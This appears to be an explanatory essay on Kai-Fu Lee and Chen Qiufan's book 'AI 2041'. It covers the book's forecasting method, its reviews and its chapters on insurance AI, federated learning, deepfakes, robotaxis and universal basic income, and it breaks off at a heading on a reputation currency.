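# "AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future" by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan

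## What kind of book is "AI 2041", and how was it received?

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, is a book about how artificial intelligence might change everyday life by 2041. It came out in September 2021. Chen, a Chinese science-fiction writer, wrote ten short stories. Lee, a computer scientist and investor, followed each one with an essay explaining the technologies in the story and what could go wrong with them. The title refers to the year twenty years after publication, and Lee says he also noticed that "41" looks a bit like "AI".

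### The authors

Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Apple, SGI and Microsoft before running Google China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. His previous book, *AI Superpowers* (2018), argued that the United States led in AI research while China was quicker to turn it into products. He has since founded an AI company, 01.AI.

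Chen comes from Shantou in southern China and has worked for Google, the search company Baidu and a virtual-reality start-up. Readers abroad know him mainly for the novel *Waste Tide*. In *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling* (Haime, 2022), an interview for The Wire China, he said his first published story was about aliens who enslave people by giving them everything they want. *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* (Li, 2026) reported his seventh Galaxy Award, a Chinese science-fiction honour, in September 2026.

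Lee and Chen were colleagues at Google. In 2019, before this book, Chen won a literary magazine's competition with "State of Trance", which he co-wrote with an AI model trained on his own fiction. In *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a review for the magazine Blood Knife, Hernandez credits Lee with developing the model and adds that one of the judges was also an AI.

### Stories with commentary

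Each chapter opens with a short note from Lee, followed by Chen's story and then Lee's commentary. Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and Andy Dudak, Emily Jin, Blake Stone-Banks and Benjamin Zhou translated them into English, according to Author Wars' *AI 2041*, a bibliographic record of the first British edition.

Lee calls the book "scientific fiction", meaning stories limited to technology that exists or can reasonably be expected within twenty years. In his short summary for the Next Big Idea Club, also titled *AI 2041*, he gives time travel and self-conscious robots as examples of what the label rules out. Some of the readers he wanted had not opened a novel since college, and he also hoped a different name would put them at ease.

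Most of the technologies in the book depend on deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Such a network is a long chain of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. In Lee's example in the summary, YouTube, engineers feed the network records of what people have watched, and it predicts which video each person will click next. A training program then adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network predicts well, although no programmer wrote a rule about who likes what. Strategic Finance's *AI 20 Years from Now* quotes Lee as saying in the book that the "reason" for any one output is too complex to explain fully to a human.

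The engineers specify the objective function, the quantity that the system must maximize or minimize. For a video site, that might be clicks or minutes watched. Anything left out of the objective function, such as the viewer's sleep, does not affect training. Lee introduces this problem with the first story, about an insurance program, and returns to it often.

The stories are ordered roughly from basic to advanced technology. Lee says the first seven cover applications in different industries, while the last three and "The Holy Driver" are more about social and geopolitical questions.

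| Story | Setting | Main technologies | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Golden Elephant | Mumbai | Deep learning, big data, online finance | An insurance program interferes with a teenager's romance. |
| 2. Gods Behind the Masks | Lagos | Computer vision, deepfakes, biometrics | A young video maker takes a job producing a deepfake. |
| 3. Twin Sparrows | Seoul | Language processing, GPT-3, AI in education | Orphaned twins grow up with very different AI tutors. |
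| 4. Contactless Love | Shanghai | AI in health care, AlphaFold, robots | Fear of infection keeps a woman from meeting the man she loves. |
| 5. My Haunting Idol | Tokyo | Virtual and augmented reality, brain-computer interfaces | A fan investigates the death of a pop star. |
| 6. The Holy Driver | Sri Lanka | Autonomous vehicles, smart cities | A young man learns to steer distant cars by remote control. |
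| 7. Quantum Genocide | Munich, Iceland and elsewhere | Quantum computers, bitcoin security, autonomous weapons | A physicist bent on revenge unleashes swarms of drones. |
| 8. The Job Savior | San Francisco | Job displacement, universal basic income | A company finds new occupations for people whom AI has replaced. |
| 9. Isle of Happiness | Qatar | Personal data, privacy computing | A magnate invites selected guests to an island where AI tries to make them happy. |
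| 10. Dreaming of Plenitude | Australia | New economic models, the future of money | A caregiver looks after an ageing scientist in a society of abundance. |

Three of these stories are less closely related to the book's main disputes. In "Twin Sparrows", the brothers' AI tutors talk with them, teach them and contribute to their growing rivalry. Lee uses the story to explain how computers process language, a field he expected to grow explosively.

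"Contactless Love" is set in a Shanghai full of robots and automated health checks, where a pandemic has lasted for years and the heroine must decide whether to go outdoors for love. In his commentary, Lee presents health care as the industry AI is most likely to transform, and he ranks AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as AI's greatest achievement for science up to that time.

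The heroine of "My Haunting Idol" summons the ghost of her favourite singer to help solve his murder, as part of an entertainment that overlays virtual elements on the real world. Hernandez points out the twist that the singer was only ever a virtual character.

### How Lee made the forecasts

Lee began by estimating when each technology would mature, in what he calls a "technology map". He considered how long companies would need to gather data and refine their systems, and how easily they could turn the result into a product in a given industry. He also allowed for regulation and other obstacles, and looked for conflicts that might make a story. Chen then built plots on these forecasts, adding characters and settings. By Chen's account, the team also read recent research papers, talked to specialists, visited AI companies and took part in a World Economic Forum workshop.

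Lee writes that the stories rest on technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood of coming to pass" by 2041, though he may have overestimated or underestimated some. He bases this on four decades in AI research and product development and on having managed $3 billion in technology investments. To be cautious, he extrapolated from existing technology and mostly left out fundamental breakthroughs. He estimated that AI had reached less than 10 percent of industries, so a great deal could change even if research made no further progress.

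Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese, says that Lee's introduction lists over 70 technologies covered by the 80 percent figure. Lee's own sentence refers to the technologies behind the stories without giving a count, and it most naturally means that each one separately meets the 80 percent threshold.

One can use Robbins's number to work out what Lee's claim implies. If there are exactly 70 technologies and each has exactly an 80 percent chance of arriving, the expected number of arrivals is 0.8 × 70 = 56, so Lee should expect fourteen failures. If the outcomes are also independent, the chance that all 70 arrive is 0.8^70, or about 1 in 6 million. Lee wrote "greater than", so both results are lower limits. At 90 percent each, the expected number rises to 63 and the chance that all 70 arrive rises to about 1 in 1,600.

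The outcomes for these technologies are probably not independent, because so many of them rely on deep learning. A lasting stall in deep learning would cause many to fail together, and rapid progress would help many succeed. This correlation leaves the expected total at 56 but makes a result far above or below it much more likely.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single story. If a plot needs five independent technologies and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving, the chance of all five arriving is only about 33 percent. Lee calls the book "a responsible and likely set of scenarios", but that does not follow from his figure, because a world that contains all the technologies can be unlikely even if each one is likely.

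The forecasts are harder to score than to calculate with. "Coming to pass" might mean a laboratory demonstration, a product on sale or something that most people use, and a judge would have to choose one of these meanings for every item. Lee's claims about the present raise the same difficulty. He wrote in 2021 that AI had surpassed humans at recognising speech and objects, but whether that is true depends on the test. His introduction also gives no separate probability for each technology and no interim dates, so before 2041 a reader can only judge whether a technology seems to be on its way.

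### A decision to be hopeful

Lee's percentage covers only whether a technology will exist, not whether people will be better off for it. Chen told Haime that he and Lee decided at the very beginning to make the book more positive. He argued that humanity faces climate change and pandemics, and that technology is "the only valid tool we have in hand". He and Lee also thought that films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had given the public a false picture of AI, and that a more realistic one might draw young people into research. Chen made a similar case to Spry (2021) in *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*, an interview for Space.com, saying that people who want to create a better future must first be able to imagine it.

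In his introduction, Lee complains that people learn about AI from science fiction, from journalists who favour alarming exceptions, and from famous people whose expertise lies elsewhere. He wanted to tell the "real" story in a balanced but also "constructive and hopeful" way.

Some reviewers thought this amounted to advertising. The subtitle of Hernandez's review describes the book as "more interested in AI boosterism than real inquiry". His examples from the stories are unemployed people doing fake jobs in a virtual world and a wristband that scores its wearer's compassion. He argues that other writers would have turned these into dystopias, whereas Lee and Chen treat the darkest outcomes as worst cases and trust human virtue to fix the rest.

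The title of Conn's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Tyranny of Neutrality in "AI 2041"*, points to another weak spot. Lee writes that AI, like most technologies, is "inherently neither good nor evil", which is hard to reconcile with his own explanation of objective functions. Somebody has to choose the quantity that a system pursues, and in "The Golden Elephant" an insurance company chooses it. Even if the underlying mathematics is neutral, the finished product is not neutral between the company and the family that uses it.

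Lee and Chen defend the book partly by saying they never hid the dangers. Chen told Haime that some readers called the book bright, while others said it was the darkest thing they had read. Lee goes further in his Next Big Idea Club summary, arguing that new technology is the best cure for the harms of technology. He gives the example of the circuit breaker, which was invented to stop electricity from killing people. He accepts that regulation is needed too, but expects researchers to solve many of the problems AI causes.

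Hernandez is right about the tone, since Chen confirms that it was a choice rather than a finding. That is a reason not to read the stories' hopeful endings as part of the forecast. Lee also invests in AI, and the $3 billion he cites as a credential gives him an interest in the public viewing AI favorably. But the commentary is more than "boosterism". Robbins, who has his own complaints, credits Lee with drawing attention to privacy violations, deepfakes, rising inequality and autonomous killing machines. Chen's own outlook wasn't especially optimistic either. When Haime asked him in 2022 about governments that misuse data, he predicted war and extremism unless societies invent an alternative to capitalism and to the modern system of government.

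### Reviews and the 2024 edition

Reviewers who judged the book as literature liked its format more consistently than its fiction. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Wolfe was initially sceptical about pairing stories with "science fact" essays but found this example enjoyable and enlightening. He praised Lee as a lively popular science writer. He thought Chen was at his best when the characters drove the story, and ranked "Dreaming of Plenitude" among the strongest because they did. Other plots strayed from their subject. "The Holy Driver" is supposed to introduce autonomous vehicles, but its climax is a car chase with a human at the controls, which Wolfe considered no more high-tech than a *Fast and Furious* film. He also found some of Chen's passages so abstract that they could almost have come from Lee's commentary.

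Robbins had the same complaint. He called the quality of the fiction "highly variable" and said its main fault was telling where it should show, as when the narrator of "Twin Sparrows" announces that virtual reality has given a boy greater emotional connection with the world. Even so, Robbins thought the characters were sympathetic enough to keep a reader engaged, and he recommended the commentary to complete beginners. Both men's criticisms stem from the format, because the stories have to teach and the teaching sometimes leaves too little room for drama.

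Author Wars lists two reviews of the book in The New York Times Book Review, one by the novelist and critic Amal El-Mohtar in December 2021 and one by Stephen Marche in February 2024. The British paperback quotes the newspaper's praise, "a good book to start arguments with," without naming the reviewer. Penguin Random House, the book's American publisher, says The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and the Financial Times all put it on their lists of the year's best books.

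The paperback came out in 2024, on 5 March in North America according to Penguin Random House Canada's *AI 2041*. It has a new foreword, which Lee wrote in the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Lee compares the release to a volcano. He writes that he knew in 2021 that something momentous was close, but not how explosive it would be. He calls the new period "AI 2.0". In AI 1.0, engineers trained a separate model for each task on data that people had laboriously labelled. A single AI 2.0 model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text and images and can then do many kinds of work.

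Much of the foreword matches news to the book's chapters. Lee likens Pi, a chatbot companion from Inflection AI, to the tutors in "Twin Sparrows", and he writes that the drone swarm in "Quantum Genocide" no longer looks so far-fetched. He also quotes his own accurate 2021 prediction that a successor to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could become a platform on which tens of thousands of developers build applications. However, he doesn't withdraw any forecasts or revise any probabilities, even though the change he describes affects his premises. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (2021), his TIME essay on the book's publication, he had written that AI's power lay in "single-domain tasks", a limitation he assigns in the foreword to the age that has just ended.

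## What does the book say about personal data, deepfakes and driverless cars?

### An insurer in Mumbai

The AI in "The Golden Elephant" (Chen, 2021) prices insurance, and is the kind of single-domain system Lee had in mind in 2021. The mother of Nayana, a tenth-grader in Mumbai, has bought a half-price policy from Ganesh Insurance. In return, the family shares its data and installs the company's apps, and the premium rises or falls with everyone's behaviour. Much of this is good for the family. The father gives up smoking and drives less wildly, the grandparents take their medicine, and everybody keeps sweets away from Nayana's little brother.

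Then Nayana falls for a classmate, Sahej, and the apps interfere. Odd notifications interrupt her whenever she looks at his page. When she phones him, the premium rises by 0.73 rupees before he picks up. Sahej is a Dalit, from the group that higher castes once called "untouchables". He tells her that the AI doesn't need a definition of caste, because it has its users' history and an instruction to make premiums as low as possible.

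His account needs one repair. A program with no objective except low premiums would set them all to zero, so the quantity behind the premium has to be the expected cost of the family's claims: the probability of each claim multiplied by its size. Chen doesn't spell out the calculation, but ordinary machine learning could produce the result like this:

1. The insurer trains a network on past customers' records to predict claims from addresses, purchases, journeys and contacts.
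2. Discrimination has left many Dalits poorer and in less healthy districts, so people who live, shop and travel as they do have made larger claims.
3. The network learns that these habits predict claims. The records contain no entry for caste, but address, income and contacts together largely give it away.
4. Nayana starts phoning Sahej and heading towards his neighbourhood. Her data now look slightly more like those of expensive customers, and her family's premium goes up.
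5. The apps try out different notifications and repeat whichever ones lower the predicted cost. Those turn out to be the ones that keep her away from him.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network estimates Nayana's chance of a 10,000-rupee claim at 10 percent before she meets Sahej and 12 percent afterwards. Her expected cost rises from 1,000 to 1,200 rupees, and the insurer charges her the extra 200 for the friendship, even though phoning a boy from a poor district doesn't make her ill. The network has found a correlation, and the apps treat it as a cause. The mistake is hard to correct because an insurer that keeps such couples apart never collects the records that would show their relationships are harmless.

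In the story, Nayana solves the problem by disobeying. Her mother tells her that some risks are worth taking, and she follows Sahej towards Dharavi, once a huge slum, with her phone buzzing all the way. Disobeying is easier for her than for Sahej, whose mother is ill and whose family can only afford insurance at a special rate. He won't enter a restaurant with Nayana because the indulgence would cost his family money.

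Lee's commentary offers two remedies, according to Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on the book. Engineers can give AI more complex objective functions, or keep humans involved so that the objectives stay beneficial, an idea Lee takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first remedy might mean minimising "expected claims + λ × harm to the customer", where λ sets how much the harm counts. Somebody still has to define harm and choose λ, and an insurer that chooses zero would again be minimising only expected claims.

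Lee partly anticipates this in his TIME essay, which asks investors to tie companies' interests to users' long-term benefit and suggests that watchdogs publish dashboards comparing companies on measures such as complaints about bias. A dashboard would probably miss Ganesh Insurance, though, because few people complain about 0.73 rupees. An auditor checking whether premiums differ by caste would also need to know the customers' castes, and Sahej's school hides his to protect him. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies less on complaints. It classes AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for bias.

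Chen returned to the theme in an October 2026 interview with Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding (*Китайский фантаст Чэнь Цюфань*, 2026). He predicted that people will increasingly hand decisions over to AI. He said that calculators reduced the need for mental arithmetic and GPS the need to remember routes, and he expects AI to reduce the need for writing next, then for decision-making. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, since people could fill the freed time with reflection as easily as with more noise.

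Nayana had already noticed in 2021 that her relatives' brains went on "autopilot" once money was involved. Her story is disturbing because Ganesh Insurance profits when its customers decide as it wishes. The comparison with calculators leaves this out, since a calculator's maker gains nothing from one answer rather than another.

### Happiness and private data in Qatar

In "Isle of Happiness," a magnate gives his AI the kinder objective of making his guests happy, and lets it use their personal data. Wolfe thought the experiment showed only how hard happiness is to quantify.

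One difficulty is that people get used to things. According to the Principus notes, Lee cites 1970s research by the psychologist Philip Brickman, who compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than a control group. The accident victims were less happy at the time, but expected to be as happy in future as the controls did. Psychologists call this tendency to drift back towards a fixed level of happiness the "hedonic treadmill".

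A toy model shows how the hedonic treadmill affects an AI that maximises momentary pleasure. Suppose a guest's happiness is the pleasantness of his surroundings minus the level he is used to, and that the level he is used to closes half the gap every month. If the island makes his surroundings permanently 10 points more pleasant, he gains 10 points of happiness at first, then 5, then 2.5, and after four months only about 0.6. To hold the gain at 10, the AI would have to add another 5 points of pleasantness every month. A system that aims at lasting contentment instead needs some other measure. It could use smiles, heart rate or questionnaires, but these can give conflicting results, and a guest may regret next week what he enjoyed tonight.

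Lee expects AI in 2041 to read emotions far better than people can, but he expects only prototypes of systems that improve the deeper kinds of happiness. He also thinks users lose out when their interests conflict with those of the AI's owner, a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve.

Any such system would need extremely intimate data, and much of the commentary is about how to protect them. Lee and Chen (2022), in *KI 2041*, the German edition, list the European Union's data-protection law among its subjects, along with "privacy computing", a group of techniques for training AI on data that its owner cannot see. Lee's favourite is federated learning, which works in rounds:

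1. A central server sends a copy of the current model to every participating phone or hospital.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own records, which never leave the building or the device.
3. Each one returns only the changed numbers inside the model.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more records, and sends out the improved model.

Suppose one hospital with 300 patient records ends a round of training with 0.8 for one number in the model, and another with 100 records ends with 0.4. The server computes the weighted average, (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7, and uses that in the next round. The model has learned from 400 patient records without either hospital sharing them.

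In his book summary, Lee says federated learning "allows us to have our cake and eat it too". He is more careful in his TIME essay, where he says that it only approximates centralised training and that every privacy technique still has bottlenecks. Homomorphic encryption, which would let a company train AI on data it cannot decrypt, did not yet work for deep learning. Another candidate was a trusted execution environment, a chip that decrypts data internally and never lets them out. Federated learning can also leak information through the returned numbers. Researchers have reconstructed training pictures from them, and careful designers now add random noise or encrypt the updates before combining them.

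Chen told Haime that the arrangement in the story was "middleware", a service that sits between users and the technology giants so that people can use their data on every platform without storing it with any of them. He said in 2022 that the technology, infrastructure, policy and public understanding were all unready. Federated learning has had some practical success, and Google has used it for years to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. But with most of the chatbots that spread after 2022, users type private information into systems that run on the company's own computers.

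The book's first story also gives a reason not to rely on federated learning. Ganesh Insurance assures its customers that it uses their data anonymously and for federated learning, and Nayana compares this to a farmer reassuring a turkey a week before Thanksgiving. She is right to be suspicious, because even if the company keeps its promise and nobody reads her messages, the model still raises her premium and the apps still steer her away from Sahej. Federated learning limits who can see the data but doesn't change the objective function, so it does little to resolve the conflict between owner and user that Lee calls fundamental.

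### A deepfake in Lagos

In "Gods Behind the Masks", Lee and Chen imagine a Lagos where young people wear masks both as fashion and to defeat facial-recognition cameras. Amaka, a young video maker, goes to a job interview and finds that the employer is a front for Igbo Glory, a group that claims to represent the Igbo people. The group wants him to make an undetectable deepfake for its political ends. If he refuses, it will release its own deepfake of him kissing another man, which could send him to prison in Nigeria.

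The technique behind these videos is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. According to the Principus notes, Lee explains it as a contest between two neural networks, a forger and a detective. The forger turns random numbers into a picture, say of a dog. The detective receives a mix of forgeries and photographs of real dogs, and gives each one a probability of being real. A training program adjusts the detective to make fewer mistakes, then adjusts the forger so that the detective will give its next pictures higher probabilities. After many rounds, the engineers can discard the detective and keep a very skilled forger.

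Mathematically, both networks train on the same score:

V = average of log D(real) + average of log(1 − D(fake))

D is the probability the detective assigns to a picture being real. Training pushes the detective to raise V and the forger to lower it. If the detective gives real pictures 0.9 and fakes 0.2, V is about −0.33. If the forgeries become so good that the detective can only answer 0.5 every time, V falls to about −1.39, the highest value any detective can reach against a perfect forger.

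In *2041 envisioned*, a 2021 interview with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, Lee said that people could already barely tell real images from fake ones, and that whether computers can do so depends on how much processing forgers and detectors can each afford. This is plausible because when somebody builds a better detector, a forger can replace the GAN's own detector with it and train against it. The advantage therefore goes to whoever pays for the larger network and longer training.

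But Igbo Glory has the easier task, because it needs only one video to get through, while a website has to check every upload. Forgers also have a mathematical advantage in the long run, because a detector can only find the flaws that remain in a fake, and extra computing power doesn't help once there are none.

Lee's first remedy is for every website to scan for deepfakes as it would for viruses, and getAbstract, a service that summarises books, reports that the book predicts such "anti-deepfake software" by 2041. Lee conceded to ITU that some fakes would get past it. False alarms may be the bigger nuisance. If a site receives a million videos a day, 1,000 of them deepfakes, a detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine videos would catch 950 fakes and flag 9,990 genuine videos. More than nine out of ten alarms would be wrong. Viruses are easier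 to detect because antivirus programs can compare a file with known viruses, whereas a deepfake detector has to make a statistical guess about each new video.

Detecting deepfakes has also become harder. Most leading image and video generators now use diffusion models instead of GANs. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. A detector that has learned the typical flaws of one kind of generator often does worse on another.

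His second remedy is to authenticate a recording at the moment of capture, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Lee thought that replacing every camera and phone would take twenty years, and in the book he suggests basing the system on blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to falsify. The industry has since begun authenticating recordings without a blockchain. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching a digital signature to a file. The camera computes a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can later check whether the picture still matches. Leica sold the first camera with this function in 2023, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

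In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of them sign a picture that was not authentic. Many websites also strip the signature when a user uploads a file. And as long as most cameras don't sign anything, a missing signature is no evidence of forgery. Lee's twenty years is therefore a reasonable guess for when the method could protect someone like Amaka. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but a blackmailer is unlikely to comply.

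### Remote drivers in Sri Lanka

*The Holy Driver* (Lee and Chen, 2022), an excerpt from the book in *Motor Trend*, is about Chamal, a cocky young gamer whom a mysterious Chinese project recruits to play driving games. His father was a driver until autonomous vehicles took over the trade, and the family needs the money. Chamal puts on a helmet and a suit that lets him feel the car's movements, and earns points on missions in cities across Asia. The missions turn out to be real. In one of them, a tsunami is six minutes from Singapore, the city's automated traffic system has failed, and more than a hundred self-driving cars are stranded in the wave's path.

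In another mission, Chamal takes control of a car from its AI and stops a terrorist attack. Wolfe complained about this car chase. His objection to the chase is fair, but it applies less to the premise, because an autonomous car with remote human help is closer to how robotaxis work in 2026 than the fully independent car in Lee's forecast.

Engineers grade autonomy on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The short labels here are Lee's, from the Principus notes.

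| Level | Lee's label | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The human does everything. |
| 1 | Hands on | The car helps with steering or speed. |
| 2 | Hands off | The car does both while the human watches the road. |
| 3 | Eyes off | The car drives in some conditions, and the human takes over when it signals. |
| 4 | Mind off | The car drives within a set area or set conditions, and needs no human to take over. |
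| 5 | Steering wheel optional | The car drives everywhere a human could. |

Product names are a poor guide to these levels. Tesla long marketed its software as "full self-driving", but the Taipei Times (2023) pointed out in an opinion piece that drivers had to stay alert and ready to take over, which is level 2.

In the book, Lee expects experiments with level 5 technology around 2030, with help from smart roads and faster mobile networks, and thinks level 5 could be in use by 2040. He adds that governments will approve autonomous vehicles everywhere only once they are safer than human drivers. He was slightly more doubtful in *Kai Fu Lee* (2021), a talk for the lecture organiser How To Academy, where he put level 5 at about twenty years away, "maybe even longer". He expected the first ten years to be spent on easier uses, such as highway driving and fixed-route buses, with robotaxis to follow.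 He saw unusual events as the main obstacle, and gave the example of a car that cannot tell a baby from a puppy on the road because no company has driving data on either. The example is weak, since a network can learn the difference from ordinary photographs, but predicting what the baby will do next is a real problem.

Lee's predictions for the finished system are much bolder. In the TIME essay, he expects autonomous cars to eventually prevent 90 percent of traffic deaths. He also expects them to pass safely two inches apart, and says a passenger in a hurry will be able to offer other cars five cents to let him through. In the talk, he said governments would eventually ban people from driving on highways, though not within twenty years.

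Lee was too cautious about robotaxis, and it's too early to tell whether he was right about level 5. In early 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. The period Lee set aside for buses and highways still had about five years left. But Waymo's cars operate at level 4, in areas the company has chosen and prepared for, so they don't show whether a car can manage a mountain road after an earthquake, another of Lee's examples.

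The cars also need some human help. McKinsey's *what is a self driving car* defines remote driving as control of a vehicle by a driver who is somewhere else, which is Chamal's job. Waymo's remote staff do less. When a car meets something confusing, it sends them a question and they answer or suggest a path, but the car still does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It also said that some of them were in the Philippines, which is close to Chen's idea of a young Asian worker helping cars in distant cities.

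Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had depended on such help far more. It withdrew its robotaxis from American cities in 2023 after one ran over a pedestrian, who survived. The Taipei Times later reported that remote staff had intervened about every 6 to 8 kilometres, and concluded that the cars were "not even driverless". That is too strong if staff were mostly answering questions, but such frequent help is expensive. The expense matters because Lee also promises that on-demand cars will be cheaper for passengers. McKinsey estimated in 2024 that a fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars in a typical American city could cost $8.20 per mile driven, falling to about $1.30 by 2035 if companies operate at large scale.

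A small staff can also become a bottleneck. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them first sent a request for a human to confirm. There were so many requests at once that responses were slow, and cars stood still in the streets while they waited.

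## What does the book predict for work, income and money?

### The job finders of San Francisco

Chamal's father loses his trade to autonomous vehicles, and robotaxi companies don't need enough remote helpers to hire many former drivers. "The Job Savior" is about the same problem on a national scale. Lee and Chen imagine that the pandemic pushes American companies to automate, and that mass layoffs lead to protests. The government introduces a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Crime, addiction and depression rise among recipients, and the government repeals UBI in 2032.

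A new industry then emerges to find work for people AI has replaced. Jennifer Greenwood is a trainee at one of these companies, Synchia. Its leader teaches his staff that people who lose a job also lose part of their identity. When a large construction company prepares to automate, Synchia's rival OmegaAlliance promises all the company's workers new jobs in virtual reality. Jennifer investigates and finds that the jobs consist of meaningless tasks. Synchia and OmegaAlliance end up as partners.

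Hernandez treats these fake jobs as Chen's own solution to unemployment and calls the idea "chilling". That isn't quite fair, since the heroine exposes the jobs as fake. But her employer then joins forces with the company that invented them, so part of the objection stands. A simulated job can provide a wage and a routine, but it can make someone feel useful only until he learns that nobody needs his work.

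### Which jobs go first

In the commentary, Lee and Chen (2021) start from deep learning's main strength, finding subtle patterns in large amounts of data. A human loan officer looks at a handful of measures, such as income and net worth, while an AI can consider thousands within milliseconds. They therefore expect AI to replace routine jobs first, and entry-level jobs tend to be routine. With robots, AI can also do more and more manual work. Lee expects warehouse pickers to have been replaced long before 2041, along with many construction workers.

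He names three things that AI will probably still struggle with in 2041: creativity, which for him includes strategic planning; empathy; and dexterity, especially in unfamiliar places. He then sorts jobs by how creative and how social they are:

| | Routine work | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Little human contact | AI takes over entirely (telemarketers, insurance adjusters). | AI tools make people more productive (scientists looking for drugs). |
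| Much human contact | People and AI share the work (teachers). | People do best (executives who set strategy). |

Workers could respond by moving down or to the right in this table, but Lee feared this wouldn't be enough, according to *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), an account of his talk at the Computer History Museum that October. Workers would train for less routine jobs, and then AI would improve and replace them again. If retraining takes two years and each new job lasts eight, for example, a worker spends a fifth of his time in training. If AI improves faster and each job lasts only two years, he spends half. Lee thought this cycle could drive people to depression, drugs or a retreat into virtual reality.

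He also gave a timetable. Job displacement would peak within five to 15 years, between 2026 and 2036. Unemployment would level off after 20 to 25 years, so 2041 is the earliest year in which it would stop getting worse. Many more interesting jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear, so someone who loses a job at 45 in 2026 would be at least 70 by then. Lee's summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club is much more optimistic, with Lee and Chen calling job displacement serious but solvable.

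Lee knows about job displacement partly through his investments. He said in the talk that 80 percent of the AI companies backed by his firm, Sinovation Ventures, aim mainly to replace people. In PBS's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), he described one of the firm's investments, a company whose giant robot can do 120,000 COVID tests a day, work that lab technicians had done by hand. These investments give him good evidence of what companies are trying to do, but weaker evidence of whether they will succeed, because start-ups have to sound confident to investors. He also profits from the job losses he warns about. His warnings are unlikely to make AI popular with the public, so they don't fit the charge that he promotes it very well, though an executive hoping to cut costs might still hear them as a sales pitch.

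### Money without work

Lee doubts universal basic income mainly because it replaces a wage but not the purpose people find in work. He calls it a "broad-brush" measure and would rather have governments subsidise training for jobs that will last. The characters in "The Job Savior" lose their work and receive a basic income at about the same time. Either could explain their depression, so the story can't settle whether he is right, even as a thought experiment.

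Researchers can separate the two by giving money to some people and not to others. Three recent trials did so in rich countries:

| Trial | Payment | Who took part | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people, compared with others on unemployment benefits | 78 days of work in a year, against 72 | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
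| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people on low incomes, compared with 2,000 who received $50 a month | One to two hours less a week | Less stress in the first year, but the improvement faded |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month for three years | 122 people living alone, compared with about 1,580 others | No reduction; both groups worked about 40 hours a week | Higher life satisfaction |

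These results don't resemble the collapse in the story. The recipients didn't stop working in large numbers, and on average they were no more miserable than people who didn't get the money. The Finnish figures are the weakest, because fewer than a third of the recipients answered the well-being survey and the government changed the rules for other unemployed people halfway through. All three trials were temporary, and someone who knows the payments will end has a good reason to keep a job. The trials also took place in economies where most people who wanted work could find it. Nobody has yet tested a permanent UBI in a country where AI has taken much of the work.

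Lee's underlying claim about purpose has better support. In refugee camps in Bangladesh, the economist Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 people to a paid job, weekly cash of the same value, or neither. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those who had the job were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The refugees' lives differ greatly from those of laid-off American accountants, but the experiment separates the effect of work from the effect of income, which is what matters for Lee's claim. Together, the four studies suggest that a basic income doesn't cause the misery in "The Job Savior" but might not cure it either.

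Lee has taken a similar position outside the book. NAB Amplify, a media-industry site, quotes a magazine interview in which he said displaced people need "not just a bunch of money" but a combination of subsistence, training and help in finding a new beginning. He was willing to count some form of UBI as the subsistence, but he rejects UBI as the whole answer.

In his earlier book *AI Superpowers*, Lee listed three proposals popular in Silicon Valley (shorter hours, retraining and redistribution) and called them only "technical fixes", according to Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract*. In "AI 2041" he offers three Rs. "Relearn" means warning people early and training them for jobs such as nursing, which he also wants society to pay and respect more. "Recalibrate" means redesigning existing jobs around AI, so that a doctor leaves much of the diagnosis to software and spends more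 time with patients. "Renaissance" is the hope that people with more free time will turn to art, science and whatever else they love.

The cost of universal basic income (UBI) shows why Lee prefers training. Paying $1,000 a month to each of America's roughly 265 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, before taxes recovered any of it. As an example of corporate retraining, Lee cites an Amazon programme that pays up to $48,000 for an employee's degree. At that price, one year of UBI money would buy degrees for 66 million people, or about four in ten American workers. However, people would still need money for rent while they studied, and if Lee is right that workers will be displaced repeatedly, many would need more than one degree.

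### A reputation currency in Australia

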